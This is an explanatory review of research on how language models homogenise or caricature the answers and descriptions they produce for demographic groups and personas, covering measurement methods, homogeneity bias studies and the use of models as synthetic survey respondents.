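# Homogenisation of language model outputs across demographic groups, countries and personas, and its effect on usefulness

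## What is output homogenisation across groups, and how is it measured?

When one language model answers many people, or answers on their behalf, its replies often vary less than those people's own answers would. Researchers call this output homogenisation. It is defined relative to how people answer, so a model that always names Paris as the capital of France isn't homogenising, because people who know the answer say Paris too.

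An experiment from October 2026 gives a clear example of homogenisation. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, a large academic survey of attitudes, to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Neither was its maker's strongest model by then. They asked each model to answer 15 of the survey's questions as each person would. When asked how interested they were in politics, 33% of the real people had said "quite interested" and 55% had said "hardly" or "not at all". Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of them and GPT-5-mini for 89%. A fifth of the real people had said "not at all", an answer the models gave about once in a thousand times.

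### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that reply. Software then draws a reply at random from this distribution, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature (T) controls how often less likely options are drawn, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, it answers "no" 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% at 0.5, and never at 0. A model with a varied distribution can therefore give everybody the same reply at a temperature of 0, so a measurement of sameness is hard to interpret unless the temperature is known.

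Training shapes the distribution in two stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of human writing. Many kinds of people wrote that text, so the model can continue it in many voices. In preference tuning, the developer trains the model further to give answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. This makes the kinds of replies that raters like more probable and can make other replies less probable.

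Researchers can ask a model to answer as a particular person by giving it a persona, which is a description of that person. Suchecki and Florès told the model that it was role-playing a consumer, then listed 31 facts from a real person's survey record: country, age, schooling, household, health and so on, followed by how far each of 21 personal values was "like me". One persona was a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, in paid work and coping on her income, who cared very much about equal treatment. The prompt ended with one question, a list of options and an instruction to return only the chosen option. They sent each question separately, so the model had no earlier answers to stay consistent with. Other researchers only hint at who the person is, through a first name or a past conversation.

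The human answers used for comparison usually come from large surveys that ask thousands of people the same questions and record their demographic details. The European Social Survey draws probability samples in every country it covers. The World Values Survey extends beyond Europe, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses answers from its seventh wave, given by 91,774 people in 63 countries, on topics such as religion, immigration, corruption and what people consider morally justifiable. Because the answers are on fixed scales, researchers can calculate any group's average answer and how much its members disagree.

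### Three patterns

The word "homogenisation" covers several different faults, and a model can commit one of them while doing the reverse of another.

A model may erase differences between groups. *Necessary for What?*, a November 2026 study of two US surveys, found that models made groups look more alike than they are. Differences in people's circumstances survived, but differences in their attitudes shrank or even reversed, most of all for religion and ethnic origin. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how a hint about the user's identity shifted a model's answers. When the researchers used the same kind of hint for Black and White identities, the shifts for the two groups correlated at about 0.98. For a single group, shifts from different kinds of hint correlated at only about 0.66, so how the researchers signalled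 race mattered more than which race they signalled. This similarity between groups is not necessarily a fault, since most people would want near-identical answers when race has no bearing on a request. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the task.

Flattening is a different fault, in which the variation within a group disappears. The groups may still differ from each other, and their typical answers may be right. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared GPT-4 and several Llama models, all now old, with US election survey data on abortion and immigration. Even when a model picked a subgroup's majority opinion, it often gave that opinion a much higher probability than the share of the subgroup's real members who held it.

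The third pattern is "caricature", a word that Chen and colleagues use. The model exaggerates the differences between groups and makes each group more uniform than it is. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but for 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they account for about 1.5% among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. These are the most extreme questions in the set. The median excess on the US survey was far smaller, between 3 and 10 percentage points depending on the model and prompt, but it was positive for every model. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports that synthetic respondents, meaning models that answer surveys in place of people,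 tend to exaggerate subgroup differences and to present some answers as nearly universal.

Evidence against one pattern is not necessarily evidence against the others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that a classifier could identify a persona's demographic group from the text a model wrote for it more than 90% of the time. The paper suggests that this may show that the responses remain specific to each group. The result is evidence against erased differences but not against caricature, because caricatured text would also be easy to classify.

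The same model can compress group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found both patterns. For instance, the models erased differences in reported access to services but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other topics.

Dhingra, summarising work by Jiang and colleagues, distinguishes one model repeating the same ideas from independently trained models giving similar replies. Two models can each give less varied answers than real people do and still disagree with each other. When Suchecki and Florès asked whether most people can be trusted, the most common answer made up 43% of Gemini's replies and 33% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 19% among real people. But on average, Gemini's simulated respondents were less trusting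 than real people and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting, each by about half a standard deviation.

### Splitting the variance

A standard piece of statistics separates the three patterns. Take everyone's answers to one question and compute their variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean. It splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

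The between-group part is the variance that would remain if each person gave their group's mean answer. The within-group part is the average variance inside the groups. R-squared, sometimes called eta-squared, is the between-group part divided by the total variance. It is 0 when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 when it is enough to predict the answer exactly.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale. Group A averages 3.5, group B averages 2.5, and the variance within each group is 1.2. The overall mean is 3, so each group mean is 0.5 away from it, and the between-group variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The total variance is therefore 1.45, and R-squared is 0.25/1.45, or about 0.17. Although a one-point gap between the groups is sizeable, about five-sixths of the variance lies within them.

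Here are those people beside three imaginary models:

| Who answers | Mean, A | Mean, B | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Model that always answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Model that answers 3 or 4 equally often for A, and 2 or 3 for B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model that answers 4 for A and 2 for B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

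R-squared is undefined for the model that always answers 3, because its answers have no variance. It is 1 for the model that answers 4 for one group and 2 for the other. Neither model reproduces any of the variation within groups, but a researcher who compares only group averages would miss this. They would conclude that the first model treats the groups alike and that the second distinguishes them, with a gap twice the real one. The model that alternates between neighbouring options would look accurate on the same comparison, because its group averages are correct, even though about four-fifths of the within-group variation is missing.

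Checking the overall spread does not solve the problem either. The answers 4 and 2 have a total variance of 1, which is 69% of the human figure and might look tolerable. Similarly, across the 15 questions that Suchecki and Florès asked, Gemini's answers had on average 87% of the variance of the human ones, but the persona predicted most of it. When they used all 31 facts instead of a single group label, R-squared was 0.19 for people, 0.70 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT-5-mini. With human variance set to 1, the variance that the 31 facts could not predict was 0.81 for people, 0.26 for Gemini and 0.15 for GPT-5-mini.

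R-squared can also mislead a researcher who ignores the total variance. On interest in politics, Gemini and GPT-5-mini showed smaller differences between kinds of people than really exist, even though their R-squared values of 0.44 and 0.41 were well above the human 0.21, which looks like caricature. The models' answers had only 23% and 13% of the human variance. Multiplying each model's R-squared by its percentage gives the variation that the persona produced as a share of human variance, about 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini. The opening case combines erased differences with flattening.

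Noise in human answers does not explain the whole gap between humans and models. Much human variation may be noise that a model need not reproduce, since people misread questions, or tick 6 one week and 7 the next. But even if half of the variance in human answers were error, removing it would double the human R-squared to only about 0.38, while the models' would still be near 0.7. Suchecki and Florès ran a version of this check, and the gap remained.

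Random variation between a model's runs also can't replace the variation between people. In the same study, GPT-5-mini, which runs at a fixed temperature of 1, answered three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between runs was 12% of the human variation that the personas left unexplained. A higher temperature, where a model allows one, would make the answers vary more, but it would not add the personal histories that make two people with the same profile disagree.

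### What each kind of measure can show

When a model writes stories or descriptions there are no scale points to average, so researchers turn the text into numbers. A sentence embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes for a passage, after training that gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. Treating each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

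cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two texts is 1 when the arrows representing them point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare two groups, a researcher can generate a hundred stories about each and average the cosine over all pairs of stories within each group. The group with the higher average has the more uniform stories. The technique grew out of tests for bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) traces those tests from comparisons of single words to comparisons of whole sentences.

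A cosine similarity of 0.6 means little without a baseline, such as human texts on the same subject or texts about another group generated from the same prompt. Two passages may score high because they share a subject or a layout. Cosine similarity also does not measure whether a description is true, and it can miss similarities in content when the wording differs. For example, Dhingra cites work in which models wrote stories in different words around largely the same plot elements. Lin and Li note that prompting a model directly has predicted its behaviour on particular tasks better than embeddings have.

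For multiple-choice answers, measures of spread are more direct. The variation ratio in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* is the share of a group that does not give the group's most common answer. On interest in politics, it is 0.65 for the real Europeans, 0.20 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-5-mini. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) uses two other measures. The first is entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and, after rescaling, 1 when answers fall evenly across the options. The second is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group answer differently. These measures detect flattening well if the researcher computes them group by group, but they don't measure accuracy, so a model that answered at random would score as highly diverse. A low score doesn't prove a fault either, because real groups sometimes agree. In the election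 data on abortion, 40% of the real subgroups had one opinion that more than 95% of their members shared.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures accuracy by comparing the share of people choosing each option with the share of model answers. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. A low value for the whole population does not show that the model is accurate for groups within it. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state a probability for each option, its divergence from the US survey was only 0.017, but with the same prompt it overstated the explanatory power of demographics more than any other model they tested on that survey. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes how average responses can come close to a survey's while losing the range of positions and their links to demographics. Several earlier comparisons had already found too little variance in model answers,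 and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that this matters when a researcher needs to know how uncertain a result is as well as how large.

Other distance measures compare respondents' full sets of answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) trains a classifier to tell real respondents from synthetic ones, which can catch odd combinations of answers that question-by-question comparisons miss. The classifier's success shows that the two populations differ, but it does not show whether the synthetic one is too uniform or wrong in some other way. More specialised measures include the homogenisation rate in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), which counts people whom a model shifts towards their group's typical answers. Others measure the coverage, uniformity and complexity of populations of personas.

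Any of these distances needs a simple baseline for comparison. Ratto compared the three leading models' answers for each group with the simplest baseline available, which gives every group the survey's overall average. The baseline was more accurate, so a completely homogenised answer came closer to the real groups than the models' attempts to tell them apart.

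## Do models describe some groups as more alike than others?

Language models may describe members of some groups, usually socially subordinate ones, as more alike than members of others. This tendency is called homogeneity bias. The idea comes from social psychology, where researchers began to report around 1980 that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. They called this the outgroup homogeneity effect. One explanation is that people meet many members of their own group and notice how they differ.

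A language model has no race or gender, so it has no outgroup in this sense. But a group's status also affects how varied it seems. *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) summarises studies in which members of both dominant and subordinate groups saw the subordinate group as more uniform. Psychologists disagree about why. People with little power may study the powerful closely because their lives depend on them. Or powerful people may really be more varied, because they are freer to ignore social norms. If so, a model that wrote somewhat more varied texts about a dominant group could be accurate. The tests below can't show whether it is, because they compare a model's texts about one group with its texts about another, not with texts written by people.

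### The first test

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, ran the first direct test on a language model. In July 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 prompts such as "Write a 30-word story about an African American man". The prompts covered eight groups (African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women) and 13 kinds of text, including biographies, horror stories and social media profiles. The model gave 500 replies to each of the 104 prompts, 52,000 in all.

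Lee and colleagues then turned each reply into a sentence embedding and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of replies to the same prompt. For 500 replies, that is 124,750 pairs. The raw scores are hard to interpret because almost all pairs scored high with the encoder (the model that produces the embeddings). Ten random pairs of stories about a White American man, for example, all scored between 0.81 and 0.91. They therefore rescaled the scores to express differences between groups in standard deviations. In the most similar pair of stories about African American men, both began "In a world divided by prejudice", and one hero then "shattered stereotypes" while the other "defied" them.

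Similarity was 0.33 standard deviations higher for texts about African Americans than for texts about White Americans, 0.31 higher for Asian Americans and 0.18 higher for Hispanic Americans. It was only 0.037 higher for women than for men. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans around 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A random pair about women is more alike than a random pair about men around 51% of the time.

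All four gaps have p-values below 0.001, but we can learn very little from this. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and for a gap of a given size it shrinks as the number of observations grows. With nearly 13 million pairs, almost any gap would have a p-value this low. The pairs also aren't independent, since each text appears in 499 of them and one odd story shifts 499 scores.

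Lee and colleagues also scored the same texts with other encoders. For White Americans, the texts about women scored as more uniform than those about men by 0.11 standard deviations with one encoder, but the texts about men scored as more uniform by 0.04 with another. Both results had p-values below 0.001, which shows how misleading the p-values can be. The racial gaps kept their direction under all seven ways of scoring, which is much better evidence for them than the p-values.

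### What the scores pick up

Texts about a named group might score as similar just because they repeat the group's name. To check, Lee and colleagues deleted every word that signalled race or gender and scored the texts again. The racial gaps barely changed, to 0.34, 0.28 and 0.18, and the gender gap rose to 0.073. Repeated labels don't explain the result, but other words associated with a group may still contribute. When the researchers sorted the texts by topic, the most typical words of one topic included "salsa", "Maria" and forms of "dance" and "spicy". If a model keeps writing about salsa when asked about Hispanic Americans, that is arguably bias rather than a measurement error.

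Subject matter explains part of the gap. Hardship and adversity were the main topic of 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% of those about Asian Americans and 19% of those about Hispanic Americans, compared with 4% of those about White Americans. When the researchers told the model not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, the gap fell to 0.15 for African Americans and 0.16 for Asian Americans, but rose to 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. Gaps also remained when comparing only stories about a chef cooking for a loved one, or only texts about hardship.

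The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 described minorities with "a narrower range of human experience". This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the five most common topics covered 70% of the texts about White Americans, a higher share than for any other group. Those texts also weren't a neutral baseline, since seven of the 20 stories about a White American man that the paper prints as a random sample mention privilege. Writers rarely specify that a character is White, so a prompt that does so may lead the model to write about race. Lee and colleagues suspect that this made the texts about White Americans more uniform, in which case the real gap is larger than the paper measured.

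The encoder might also be biased. It learned from human writing, so it may represent texts about minorities as more alike than they are. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided encoders by asking GPT-4 for single words or short expressions, such as the sport that a person with a particular first name is playing. They used 15 names for each of the eight groups, 50 completions per name and 18 human activities. Their measure was the probability that two random completions differ:

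P = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₘ²)

Here p₁ is the share of completions that give the first answer, and so on for all m answers. P is 0 if every completion is "basketball", and 0.5 if half are "basketball" and half are "tennis".

There was no consistent bias. Completions for African American names were less varied than those for White names in 10 activities and more varied in 8. Completions for women were less varied than those for men in 8 activities and more varied in 9. Lee and Lai then replaced the word "person" with "individual" in the prompts. If the effects were stable, about 60 of the 72 group comparisons should have reproduced the original effect within their margin of error, but only 7 did. Although the test is strict, since an effect could fail it by changing in size while keeping its direction, this is a poor result for such a trivial change.

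Lee and Lai suggest that the earlier finding may have come from the encoders. Their single-word completions don't establish this, because one word can't show plot, tone or style, and a model could vary the sports while telling the same story about every athlete. The racial gaps also remained after the group words were deleted, which counts against the explanation that the encoders simply react to labels. Lee and Lai do show, however, that the bias depends heavily on what a model writes about. For instance, White names consistently got a wider variety of sports than other names. When the prompts left the activity open, completions for women were less varied overall than those for men.

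### Other models

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the similarity test on six models. They wrote 200 templates for 30-word stories on topics such as moral dilemmas, power cuts and lost possessions, and filled in each one for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The table gives the differences in raw cosine similarity. A positive number means the stories about Black people, or about women, were more alike. The last column gives R-squared for race and gender together.

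| Model | Black minus White | Women minus men | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Chocolatine-Fusion 14B | −0.010 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Phi-4 (compressed) | 0.028 | −0.008 | 0.022 |

Five of the six models showed the expected racial gap, and five showed the expected gender gap. The two exceptions were slight reversals in small open models. The largest gaps were a little over a third of a standard deviation, about as big as the racial gaps in GPT-3.5.

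However, the gender gap was larger than the racial gap in four of the six models, whereas in GPT-3.5 it was far smaller. The choice of encoder doesn't explain this difference. When Lee and colleagues scored the GPT-3.5 texts with the encoder that Lee and Jeon later used, the gender gap was still only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the racial gaps. The change must come from either the models or the prompts, but these two studies can't establish which.

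These results may not hold for the models people use at the end of 2026. The newest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Messi Lee is the lead author of every similarity test described here, so there is little independent replication among them. Another kind of gender bias has also been found to vary between recent models. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked them to imagine the writer. Three models assigned stereotypically feminine phrases to boys more often than masculine phrases to girls. Two did the reverse, and five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no clear difference. The study didn't measure how varied the imagined writers were, but if one gender bias changes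 direction between vendors, another may too.

### Temperature and word choice

Lee tested whether the bias in GPT-4o mini came from sampling too narrowly, in which case a user could reduce it by raising the temperature. The model wrote fifty 50-word stories about each of 60 computer-generated faces, from prompts that contained no group labels. Lee tried five temperatures from 0 to 2 and, separately, five values of top p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The bias appeared in the expected direction in 19 of the 20 comparisons by race or gender.

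The racial gap fell only from 0.33 to 0.25 standard deviations as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. It was 0.05 at 1.5 and slightly reversed at 2, where model text is often barely coherent. The gender gap grew from 0.35 at a temperature of 0 to 0.47 at 1.5, then dropped to 0.26 at 2. Raising the temperature to 1.5 to make stories about Black people more varied, relative to stories about White people, would therefore have widened the gap between women and men.

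Two of the ten runs should have been identical, because both settings default to 1. The racial gap was 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other, although the reported standard errors were only about 0.002. The uncertainty in these studies is evidently much larger than reported, and small differences between settings or models may be noise.

Lee and Jeon looked for an explanation in the probabilities themselves. Perhaps a model has fewer likely next words when it writes about a Black woman than when it writes about a White man. They recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each point in a story and computed the entropy:

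H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... + p₂₀ log₂ p₂₀)

The entropy is not rescaled, so it is 1 when two tokens are equally likely and can go higher. If narrow word choice caused the bias, entropy should be lower for the groups with more uniform stories. It did not differ between women and men in any of the six models. For race, it was slightly lower for Black people in DeepSeek V3 and higher in Chocolatine. Those differences match the direction of each model's racial gap, so word choice may contribute in those two models. The paper's text also lists GPT-4.1, but its table does not mark that difference as significant.

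An earlier version of the same paper, *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, January 2025), reached a different conclusion. It reported lower entropy for Black people and women in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2, and proposed that this might partly explain the bias. Two other models did not show this pattern. That version used pictures of faces and a single kind of request. The May revision used written labels and the 200 templates instead, and GPT-4 Turbo, which was tested in both versions, no longer showed a significant difference. The revised design is more convincing because it doesn't depend on one prompt.

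Even so, the null result rules out less than the new title suggests. Entropy measures uncertainty over words, regardless of their meaning. If a model is equally likely to write that a hero "shattered" or "defied" stereotypes, the entropy at that word is 1 bit, but the story is the same either way. A model could therefore have many likely options at every word and still write the same plot each time. Lee and Jeon think the cause lies in the training data or in how models represent groups.

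### What the descriptions contain

A similarity score doesn't show what the texts have in common, so other researchers have studied their content. In 2023, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe people from different groups. They called the results "marked personas", after the linguistic term "marked", which describes a group that speakers name because it departs from an assumed default, as in "woman doctor". According to Lin and Li, stories about Chinese people included kung fu, and descriptions of Latina women often used words like "passionate", "vibrant" and "curvaceous". These words are mostly complimentary, so a test that looked only for negative language would miss the problem.

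*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) found a similar pattern for queer people in open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. When the researchers asked a small Llama model playing a man where he worked, it answered that he was an engineer at a heavy machinery factory. When it played a queer man, it answered that he was a librarian at a community centre and stressed how inclusive the centre was. Across everyday questions like this, replies from queer personas referred to the speaker's gender or sexuality more often than replies from other personas, by 40 to 58 percentage points depending on the model. The same small Llama model scored the replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

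Developers' attempts to make models respectful may add to the effect. For *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected more than 10,000 completions from one public model. When a question concerned a minority, the replies stressed diversity and equity so strongly that this overshadowed the group's other characteristics. The stories about privileged White men may have a similar cause.

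A model can also restrict a group to one role. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examined stories from five models about pairs of characters, such as a star student and a struggling one. It divided each group's share of the struggling students by its share of the star students, so a ratio of 1 means the group had equal shares of both roles. For White female characters, the median was 0.25. For Latino male characters in stories by Claude 2.0, it was about 1,300. The exact number means little, because dividing by a share close to zero gives a very large ratio, but it shows that Claude 2.0 almost never cast a Latino boy as the star student.

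### Would a reader notice?

Readers don't measure similarity across 500 stories about the same kind of person. With a gap of 0.33 standard deviations, a reader comparing one pair of texts about African Americans with one pair about White Americans would find the first pair more alike only slightly more often than chance. They would not notice the gender gap in GPT-3.5. Similarity scores alone would leave reasonable doubt about whether homogeneity bias matters to readers.

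The differences in content are much easier to notice. Someone who read ten of the GPT-3.5 texts about African Americans would find about four that were mainly about hardship, but would usually find none in ten texts about White Americans. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether this changes what readers think. They cite experiments in which people who came to see a group as more varied showed less prejudice towards it. Uniform stories could plausibly have the opposite effect, but those experiments didn't test that.

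The harm may also depend on a group's history. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), which mainly studies reduced variety in survey answers, argues that a loss of variety does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, such as Black people. On this view, an equal loss of variety for two groups could still be unfair to one of them.

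One misdirected answer can matter more to a user than whether many answers are similar. Ghosal and colleagues had models play a doctor talking to a patient. The doctor's replies focused more on gender or sexuality than on the medical setting more often when the prompt described the patient as queer. The difference from other patients was 4 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 and 34 for Gemma 3. They compare this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which clinicians treat a transgender patient's unrelated complaint as a matter of gender. Such a reply would give a patient with a broken arm worse help, even if the model worded it differently each time.

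## Can a model stand in for survey respondents from a group?

Uniformity in a model's answers matters more when those answers replace the answers of real people in a group. Researchers and companies already use synthetic respondents to estimate opinions, test products and try out questionnaires, largely because surveying people is expensive. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. A model can produce the same number of answers in minutes for a fraction of the price.

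### The case for synthetic respondents

A 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularised the idea. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and turned each record into a first-person backstory with details including race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then predicted how that person had voted. Across three presidential elections, its predictions correlated with the real votes at between 0.90 and 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of the research. These are tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two yes-or-no answers would be related if each reflected an underlying continuous scale. They are usually higher than ordinary correlations for the same data.

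But a US presidential vote is an easy test. Most people who call themselves conservative Republicans vote Republican, so a model that gives the typical answer for each backstory is usually right and misses little variation among people with the same backstory. Suchecki and Florès describe a later study of the 2024 election in which adding party and ideology to the persona improved predictions more consistently than any other choice. Most survey questions have no predictor as good as party.

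Synthetic respondents have had a more practical success in market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier and colleagues tested synthetic consumers on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, which had already collected 9,300 human responses. They had the model write what the consumer thought of buying the product, rather than give a rating. Software then compared the embedding of that text with the embeddings of reference statements, one for each point on the rating scale, and converted the similarities into a distribution of ratings. Suchecki and Florès report that this method ranked the products about 90% as well as human retest reliability allows, a limit that exists because people who take the same survey twice don't answer identically.

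Maier and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for ratings directly. With written product descriptions, it still reached 89% or 90% of the human ceiling for ranking, depending on the temperature. But it scored only 0.36 or 0.37 on a measure of how well the spread of its ratings matched the human spread, where 1 is a perfect match. The free-text method scored above 0.85. A model can evidently rank products well while badly misrepresenting how much consumers disagree about them, and a company that checked only the ranking would miss this.

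### Lost variety within groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested open-ended answers, which have more variety to lose. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. The nine questions included what it is like to be a woman in America and what the person thinks about immigration. For each identity, they compared 100 human answers with 100 answers from each of four models playing that identity. The models date from mid-2023, and the strongest was GPT-4.

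Wang and colleagues measured the variety of answers in four ways. They calculated the share of words and word pairs that were unique, the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two answers, and the total variance of those embeddings. They also sorted the answers into multiple-choice categories and counted how many different positions appeared. This last measure is a useful check on the others because it ignores wording. They report flattening in all four models. Raising the temperature reduced the flattening but did not remove it.

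The models' answers also resembled outsiders' guesses. Some participants had answered as members of a group to which they did not belong. On the question about life as a member of the group, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of both outsiders and actual members, using six measures for each of the four models. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Playing such a person, GPT-4 based its view of immigration on "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". For White people, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons, so the models misrepresented more than just marginalised groups.

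The argument that flattening harms marginalised groups most rests on the history of one-dimensional portrayals mentioned earlier, so it doesn't require models to treat those groups worst. Wang and colleagues add that outsiders have often spoken for these groups, and that a synthetic survey would repeat this. Such a survey can also hide differences between overlapping groups. If a model gives one typical woman's answer for all women, readers won't learn how Black women's experiences differ from White women's. The argument is less persuasive when the group would otherwise not be surveyed at all. Wang and colleagues accept that synthetic answers may be justified in a pilot study, or when a human study would be unaffordable or would expose people to distressing material.

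*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* shows that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions can vary much less within a demographic group than real people's do. The researchers divided 6,475 participants in a 2020 US election survey into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. They read each model's probability for every answer directly, so the temperature setting didn't affect the results. They counted the subgroups in which more than 95% gave the same answer. On abortion, this was the case for 40% of the real subgroups and 80% of GPT-4's, and on immigration for 30% of the real subgroups and nearly all of GPT-4's.

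The human figures for near-unanimous subgroups are probably too high. The subgroups averaged only 16 people, and many must have been much smaller. A subgroup with one member is always unanimous. A larger survey would find fewer near-unanimous subgroups, so the real gap between people and GPT-4 is likely to be wider than 40% against 80%. A mid-sized Llama model had the best result, matching the human figure of 40% on abortion, but this match means less because tiny subgroups may have inflated that figure.

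The same study found that adding a characteristic to the personas could change GPT-4's most common answer overall. When the personas specified sex, race and education, the most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one. When the researchers added religion and combined the subgroups in their real proportions, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. This cannot happen with real survey data, because the subgroups add up to the same total however many characteristics the analyst uses to divide the respondents.

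### Matching each synthetic respondent to a real person

Suchecki and Florès could examine individuals as well as groups, because each of their 14,000 synthetic respondents (500 from each of 28 countries) had a real counterpart who had answered the same 15 questions.

The 31 facts in each persona accounted for 19.2% of the variance in real people's answers. In the models' answers, the same facts produced variance equal to 61.7% of the total human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini, which is 3.2 and 2.4 times as much as they produced among real people. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the synthetic answer far more strongly than the same facts determine a real person's answer.

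The models' over-determined answers exaggerated the differences between profiles as well as losing the differences within them. The most accurate predictions possible from the 31 facts would give everyone the average answer for their profile, and would have a variance of about 0.19. The models' answers varied with the persona much more than that. The most extreme case was the question of whether children should learn obedience above all, where the persona-driven variance was about 1.22 in both models, more than the entire variance of the human answers.

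Gemini's answers correlated with those of the matched person at only 0.28, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. A regression using the same 31 facts reached 0.44. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's real answers to the same questions, but its higher correlation shows that the facts contained more information about individuals than the models extracted.

However, a simulated population can be good even if its answers correlate weakly with those of the real respondents. Suppose we replaced every respondent with another real person who shared the same 31 facts. Whatever the facts explain would stay the same and everything else would be unrelated, so the two sets of answers would correlate at only about 0.19. That is lower than the correlation for either model, yet the replacements would be a good sample for a pollster. One set of answers can't both predict individuals as well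 as possible and fully reproduce a population. The best prediction gives everyone with the same profile the same answer, but people with the same profile disagree in a realistic population.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, found the same conflict in a different set of models. They gave four models profiles of more than 10,000 Europeans and asked for their attitudes to AI. Of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals on all three topics, but the standard deviation of its answers was only 38% to 54% of the human figure. GPT-4.1 mini made larger errors but kept 79% to 85% of the human spread. A conventional machine-learning method trained on real answers predicted individuals better than all four models, but also lost about half the spread. More spread isn't always better. On general attitudes to AI,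 Grok 4.1 Fast's answers varied a third more than people's did and had the largest errors.

The synthetic answers were also too consistent from one question to the next. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the answers to the 15 questions contain:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ... + λ₁₅²)

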